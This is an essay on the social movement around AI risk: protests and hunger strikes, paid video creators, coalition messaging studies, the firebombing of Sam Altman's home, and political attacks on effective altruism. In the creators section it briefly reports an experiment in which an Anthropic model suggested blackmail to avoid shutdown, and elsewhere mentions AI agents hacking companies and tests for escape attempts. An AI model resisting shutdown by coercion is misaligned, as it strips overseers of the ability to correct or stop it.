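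The hunger strikes of September 2025 required even greater sacrifice. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went without food for about 30 days outside Anthropic's office to demand that it stop developing AI. In London, Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind for about a week, and Denys Sheremet for 16 days. Trazzi asked only that the company's chief executive promise to stop releasing more powerful models if its competitors did the same. Neither company agreed. Like Coxon's lost shares, the strikes showed sincerity, but few people worried about AI could imagine joining them.

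Trazzi later organised a march in San Francisco in March 2026, again asking companies to pause if the others would. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. By 13 September, Coxon's first post had received 169 million views. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached over 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. Yet the November protest, where Coxon spoke, drew little more than 100 people. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the March protest was on a Saturday and the November one was on a Thursday, when people had work. Still, the enormous increase in attention doesn't seem to have produced a comparable increase in protesters. Reading a post may make people angry, but it doesn't give them a group to join or a reason to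 think that protesting will help.

### Creators, unions and churches

For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take AI risk seriously. Some groups now pay online video creators to reach the wider public. The Frame Fellowship supports about a dozen creators for eight weeks and requires 60% of their posts to be about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects.

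The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. But creators have to compete for attention. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic model suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. It did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. LessWrong's developers had similar trouble with clickbait titles, even though they weren't trying to reach everyone.

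View counts also don't show whether anybody has changed their mind. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, still leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us".

Campaigners have also found allies who don't share their main fear. The coalition Sun describes includes environmentalists who oppose data centres, unions that fear for their members' jobs, social conservatives who dislike AI companions, and people who want states to keep the right to regulate AI. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told the Inquirer that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were all "fighting for the same thing". All four had endorsed a declaration, also signed by labour unions and a conservative think tank, with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". A parent worried about chatbots or a pastor who objects to AI girlfriends can agree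 with that heading without having an opinion on superintelligence.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would draw people in. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, though they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

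This method only ranks the messages against each other, so one theme would come last whether all 18 messages would persuade people to write to their representatives or none would. Nobody in the study had to write a letter or go to a meeting. The focus groups also gave a reason to doubt the winning theme. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the danger to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In terms of the social identity model, they were worried but didn't see themselves as members of a wronged group. The lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, so they had no obvious motive to make extinction look like a weak message.

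Leicht fears that a movement that tries to address everybody's concerns will end up dropping extinction. If a coalition of parents, unions and safety researchers won a law restricting chatbots for children, the parents might leave the coalition, while companies could still train superintelligence as before. A ban on new data centres might slow training a little, but companies could build them abroad. The message test gives Leicht's fear some support, because if extinction is the least persuasive theme, a sensible coalition leader will leave it out of campaign material.

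Sherman, whose own main fear is extinction, replies that campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination", and that those who refuse aren't getting anywhere. A law requiring outsiders to test the most powerful models might suit both sides, since tests can check for dangers to children as well as for attempts to escape control. People who fear extinction may be safest if they secure agreement on such a demand before the coalition forms, while the others still need their money and expertise.

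### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Sherman's career shows how hard it is to express alarm about AI without appearing to call for violence. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he told listeners that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

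Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair. Prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

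Hayek (2026), in *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder for Molotov Attack*, writes that federal and local prosecutors both charged the suspect with attempted murder. But the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2026) lists only attempted destruction of property and possession of an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under federal law. The state brought the attempted murder charges, one count for Sam Altman and one for a security guard. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that the suspect's lawyers blamed "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case a property crime at best.

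Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, he had a document that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". According to Transformer, the document reportedly also listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and he had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. If the allegations are true, fear of extinction was very probably part of his motive. That could be the case even if he was also ill.

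PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also condemned the attack, while some people on Reddit and Instagram celebrated it. Within two days, police arrested two other people for shooting at Altman's house and released them pending investigation. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama. Sun also mentions shots fired at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre, so people who turn violent over AI do not necessarily fear extinction.

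Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the firebombing on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Someone who believes a few companies are about to kill everyone could decide that violence is the lesser evil, but that conclusion doesn't follow, even for a person who cares only about results. Killing Altman would have left OpenAI's staff, computers and competitors in place, and would have discredited the people asking for laws. Blaming everyone who warns of extinction would also mean blaming Altman, who signed such a warning in 2023, and Anthropic, whose prospectus includes one. It makes more sense to hold people responsible for language that recommends violence or treats particular people as targets.

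Transformer argues that a larger movement would make such attacks less likely by giving angry people something else to do. Sun makes a similar point, noting that unions could bargain over factory automation in the twentieth century, whereas most office workers today have nobody to bargain for them. Nicole Tausch and her colleagues found some support for this in 2011, in studies of German students and of Muslims in India and Britain. People who were angry and thought their group could succeed tended to favour lawful protest. Support for violence was more closely associated with contempt for the other side and a belief that the group had little power. If the same is true here, telling people that doom is near and nothing will work is riskier than inviting them to meetings. But the studies mainly measured attitudes and intentions, and they can't explain what one man did.

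### Whether extremists help moderates

Sociologists call the part of a movement that goes further than the rest its "radical flank". Herbert Haines found in the 1980s that donations to moderate American civil rights groups had risen as black radicals became more prominent. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two experiments with 2,772 people and found that reading about a group with radical tactics increased support for a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. After Just Stop Oil blocked a British motorway in November 2022, support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%.

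Violence has a worse record. Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards Richard Nixon, perhaps enough to decide the election. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared mass non-violent campaigns with and without an armed group fighting for the same cause, and found no general benefit from having one. Campaigns with one also tended to attract fewer people.

Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI by making it look moderate. A firebombing is less likely to help, because moderates benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the attacker. Fortune called Moreno-Gama an "AI doomer" in a headline, a label that critics also use for PauseAI's members and for alignment researchers who have never been to a protest. Nobody seems to have surveyed support for these groups just before and after the attack, so its effect on that support is unknown. Even a good survey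 wouldn't show who was responsible, since a group can gain or lose support because of a crime it had nothing to do with.

An organised group can at least notice when a member becomes dangerous. In November 2025, Stop AI expelled a member who, it said, had assaulted a colleague and renounced non-violence, and it warned the police that he might be a danger to people who work on AI. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. In Moreno-Gama's case, PauseAI had only 34 messages on a public server to judge him by.

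## What hostility from outside does to the group

When Chris Lehane blamed "doomers" for the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, he grouped people who had condemned the attack with the man accused of it. People described that way may feel closer to the others being blamed, or they may stop using the group's name while keeping their beliefs. A well-known psychological model predicts that rejection draws people together, but surveys of effective altruists provide better evidence that people drop the name.

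### Closing ranks or dropping the name

*Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans* (Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey, 1999) proposed the rejection-identification model. In this model, people who see prejudice against their group as widespread and lasting feel worse because a more powerful group has shut them out. They also come to identify more strongly with their own group, and this sense of belonging partly offsets the harm.

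The 139 African Americans in the study said how much they would blame racism for ten ambiguous setbacks, such as a waiter serving them last, and how much racism had already held them back. The results fitted the model, although on balance people who saw more prejudice still felt worse. The link between rejection and identification was weak. Identification correlated at 0.26 with past experience of discrimination, which accounts for about 7% of the variation, and at only 0.09 with blaming racism for the setbacks. Participants answered all the questions on one occasion, so the study can't show that rejection came first. Branscombe and colleagues cite better evidence on this point, an experiment in which people with body piercings identified more with one another when they expected discrimination.

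Criticism of effective altruism is hardly comparable to racism, and an effective altruist can leave the group. Both differences affect the prediction. Branscombe and colleagues expected their model to apply mainly when people think the rejection is unfair. They also cite an experiment in which members of a low-status group identified with it more when they had no chance of moving to a better one. This suggests that members will identify more strongly with the group when an attack seems unfair and leaving is hard, and will stop calling themselves effective altruists when the criticism seems deserved and leaving is easy. Leaving is much harder for an alignment researcher who shares a house with her colleagues than for someone who only reads a newsletter.

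| What researchers would measure | If members close ranks | If members drop the name | If members change their minds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attachment to other members | Rises | Stays the same or falls | Falls |
| Use of the name in public | Stays the same or rises | Falls | Falls |
| Belief that AI is dangerous | Stays the same or rises | Stays the same | Falls |

Researchers would have to follow the same people before and after an attack, including those who leave. Suppose ten members rate their attachment to the group out of 10, five at 8 and five at 4, for an average of 6. If three of the less attached members leave, the average rises to 6.9, although nobody has become more attached. Researchers would also need to ask separately about private attachment and public use of the group's name, because someone can feel closer to the group and still leave it off her CV.

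### After FTX

The collapse of FTX exposed fraud by the best-known donor to effective altruism, so members had good reason to think some of the criticism was fair. By the reasoning above, that should have made them more likely to stop calling themselves effective altruists than to unite against the critics.

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 effective altruists who answered questions in December 2022 about FTX's collapse. Their average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being before the news broke. Of those surveyed, 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% said they were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly. But only 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about its principles. If the same people answered both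 questions, at least 13% had become less likely to associate themselves with the movement publicly without reporting such concerns.

Members who prioritized longtermist causes, which included AI risk in this survey, were less concerned on every question and less inclined to distance themselves. This is the closest the results come to evidence of members closing ranks, though these members may already have been more loyal before the collapse. Satisfaction fell by similar amounts in the groups that Rethink Priorities compared.

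A year later, *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers) reported on a follow-up with 398 people, 31% of whom said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. Far fewer had permanently stopped promoting them (6.3%) or stopped donating (2.5%). Most other changes, such as no longer attending events, were common only among people who were dissatisfied with the community. Satisfied members often dropped the name too, which suggests they were more concerned about their public image than losing faith. One of the researchers made the same point in the comments, and added that promoting a movement's ideas piecemeal under other names also has drawbacks for the movement.

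Average satisfaction was 6.77 in the follow-up, compared with 6.99 in the survey just after the collapse. The exact size of the original fall is uncertain because the estimate relies on people's memories. People matched across both surveys recalled their satisfaction just after the collapse as 6.9, but they had reported 7.4 at the time. Moss and colleagues suspect they were remembering a low point some weeks later. The surveys also missed most people who had left altogether, so they probably understate how many changed their minds.

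The movement did recover. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs its main conferences, says engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in a year, exceeding its target of 7.5–10%. Newcomers may account for much of this growth, so it doesn't show that the people who had dropped the name took it up again.

### Seven ideologies under one acronym

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres criticize the ideologies themselves, which is a much deeper objection than anger about a fraud. Their acronym TESCREAL covers transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. It also covers extropianism, which looks forward to endless human improvement; singularitarianism, which looks forward to the arrival of superintelligence; and cosmism, which looks forward to the spread of minds through space. Torres knows some of these circles from the inside and strongly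 disagreed when a colleague called effective altruism "the devil" in 2019, but agreed within months.

*Whose Safety?* summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that the seven overlapping ideologies are a second wave of eugenics, because they rely on early eugenicists' ideas about IQ and hope to create a being more intelligent than any person. In their account, the ideologies promise paradise and warn of apocalypse, as some religions do. Because the same technology could bring either, the fear of extinction becomes a reason to build superintelligence first. *Whose Safety?* adds the moral objection that people who add up welfare across all of humanity will count a threat as existential only if it threatens everyone, and never if it harms only one group, such as Black people.

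The claim that fear drives people to build superintelligence is fairly consistent with Anthropic's stated reasons for existing, but not with PauseAI, whose members want companies to stop. The moral objection would be just as strong if these ideologies had no connection with eugenics. Someone could accept that objection and still think that AI might kill everyone, including every group that existing systems already harm.

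Defenders have mostly replied that the seven ideologies don't belong together. In 2023 Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a transhumanist institute, called the critique a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Brennan, who investigated the rationalist cults, argued in Asterisk in 2024 that Torres treats very different movements as one and takes philosophers' thought experiments out of context. They are right that a person can give to malaria charities without wanting to colonise space. But people did carry ideas from one movement to the next. Yudkowsky, for example, went from the Extropians list to LessWrong.

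*Whose Safety?* also applied the critique to 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Of the 2,182 papers classed as safety research, 8 mentioned race, none made it central, and none named Black communities. These counts are low partly because a language model gave each paper one main subject and would have put most papers about racial bias under AI ethics, whose definition included discrimination. Safety papers could still have mentioned race in passing, but only 0.4% did.

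We can't learn much from the TESCREAL critique about whether people under attack unite or abandon their group's name, because nobody in AI safety called themselves a TESCREAList before it. Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI development to go faster, is one of the few well-known people to adopt the word. Nobody seems to have surveyed members about how the critique affected them.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

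In early September 2026 the public heard a burst of warnings about AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and AI agents had recently hacked outside companies. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among the industry leaders who called for slower development, as Dario Amodei had.

On 14 September, President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). On 16 September, an account linked to the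 department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an article in a London student newspaper, used the TESCREAL critique to explain how this situation arose.

Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists "as the enemy". The following week, a memo began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo write that its author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work in the White House. The memo said that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. It also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but didn't directly tie them to him.

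The main accusation predated the September alarm. In November 2025, Fortune reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with ties to effective altruism (Roytburg, 2025). The administration's stated objection is that safety rules would let China get ahead. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, thinks the administration was also trying to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before Congress could pass laws in response. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove a motive. Effective altruists are also a convenient target because they are mostly on the left, and attacking a little-known movement is safer for a politician than telling worried voters they are wrong.

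### How the targets responded

Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay about saving a drowning child helped inspire effective altruism, defended the movement by name. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) writes that its donors have funded charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. He credits effective altruists with warning about AI early but adds, "I am not an AI doomer." Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, also kept the name. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he calls the scrutiny a chance to explain the movement. He says AI safety gets the most emphasis now, but global health has received much more money for years.

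Singer and Robinson wanted outsiders to judge effective altruism by its record on malaria and poverty, and they neither hid the movement's name nor rallied people around the fear of AI. In 1979, Tajfel and Turner called this kind of response social creativity, in which members of a criticised group look for a comparison that favours it. The response may protect effective altruism but do some harm to AI safety, because it suggests that the worry about AI is the part of the movement that needs excusing.

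Anthropic's leaders distance themselves from the movement, and did so before this campaign. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in 2025 that "I don't identify with that terminology." Scribner notes that neither she nor her brother Dario has ever identified as an effective altruist, so they may have had no label to give up, though they may also have been avoiding one with a damaged reputation.

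Olvera (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many others stayed quiet. Olvera, who went to her first effective altruism conference in 2017, says many members, even in AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. The silence of those who stayed quiet could mean they disagree with the doomers, or that they agree and think it unwise to say so. AI safety groups that need Republican votes have an obvious reason to avoid the subject.

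There is a little evidence that attacks from outside bring members closer together. Robinson told the AFP news agency that "we're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at the movement's New York conference in October. But the movement was already growing in 2025, so the attacks may have had nothing to do with it. Another person at the conference called effective altruism "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", which does not suggest that the attacks had made him more attached to the group. The people AFP met there had also all chosen to attend, so they may not be typical of the movement. Rethink Priorities could find out more by repeating its 2022 questions about trust and public association, and adding one about attachment to other members.

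### One label for people who disagree

The memo made Amodei the face of a movement he says he doesn't belong to, and he is building the technology that protesters outside his office want to ban. Attacks on "doomers" still group him with those protesters and with alignment researchers who put the risk at 5%. Self-categorisation theory predicts that facing the same hostile outsiders will lead them to see one another as more alike.

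This doesn't seem to have won the protesters over to Anthropic, since they gathered outside its headquarters two months after the campaign began. Having a common enemy may have eased the quarrel in private, but didn't end it.

The critics of effective altruism are at least as divided as its members. In the week of the administration's first posts, *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) called the movement "a dangerous cult", and the New York Post called it a "wacky cult". In the left-wing magazine The Nation, *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) argued that the movement's excesses are "far worse" than the doomerism Trump complains about. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it to justify their wealth. A Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that its beliefs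 were "crazy" and "dangerous", though the donor had a financial stake in an AI company. These critics couldn't agree on a policy, since the White House memo accuses the movement of caring too much about foreigners and *Whose Safety?* accuses AI safety of ignoring Black people. But a member who hears "cult" from both sides could easily conclude that everyone outside is hostile, and according to the rejection-identification model, people identify more strongly with their group when rejection seems to come from everywhere.

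In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) warned about forcing opinions into mutually exclusive camps, at a time when the dispute was mainly between AI safety and AI ethics. They point out that scholars of conflict have long thought this can make a conflict more destructive. A person who worries about both biased software and extinction then has to explain which side she is on before anyone will discuss either.

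### A test of political loyalty

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed politicisation among the ways society could fail to discuss existential risk from AI properly. They meant that arguments for or against taking the risk seriously could become tightly linked with political ideologies, as beliefs about climate change had. They offered no technical remedy but thought social science might help.

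Whether an AI could escape human control is partly a scientific question. An ordinary voter has little power over the answer and little time to study it, but her friends may care a lot about which party she agrees with. If President Trump calls the danger a hoax, a Republican who takes it seriously may seem disloyal. A Democrat may start to take it seriously because she dislikes Trump, which is no better a reason than party loyalty. More education doesn't reliably prevent this. In 2012 Dan Kahan and his colleagues found that Americans who knew the most science were more divided over climate change than those who knew less.

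Singer's reply shows how hard it is to stay out of party politics once a government attacks. He criticises the administration's cuts to foreign aid and its tax cuts for the rich, cites Trump's poor approval ratings, and ends with advice for the midterm elections. He may be right on every point, but a Republican who is unsure about AI would learn from the essay that defenders of effective altruism oppose her party.

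Republicans who worry about AI face suspicion from their own side. Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025) described Trump's views on AI as "de facto GOP orthodoxy", despite warnings from Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley. In May 2026, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a letter asking him to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. Effective altruists were among the founders or early backers of Humans First, the group behind the letter. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that this made some Trump allies wonder whether the group was "astroturf", a front for wealthy donors. Voters may reasonably want to know who pays for a campaign, but its funding doesn't settle whether dangerous models should need approval.

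Among the public, worry about AI leans Democratic but is common in both parties. In the AP-NORC poll from late September 2026, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too quickly. In a 2022 Pew Research Center poll, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the United States, a gap of 55 points. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but AI seems much less partisan so far. Most Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast about two weeks after their president called the danger a hoax.

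Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and suggests that hostility to AI has grown since the campaign began. One poll can't show growth, and the AP-NORC gap may have existed before September. To find out whether the campaign changed anything, pollsters would need to compare each party's answers to the same question before and after it. An experiment could test the effect of the label by showing people the same warning about AI and randomly telling them that it came from either effective altruists or computer scientists.
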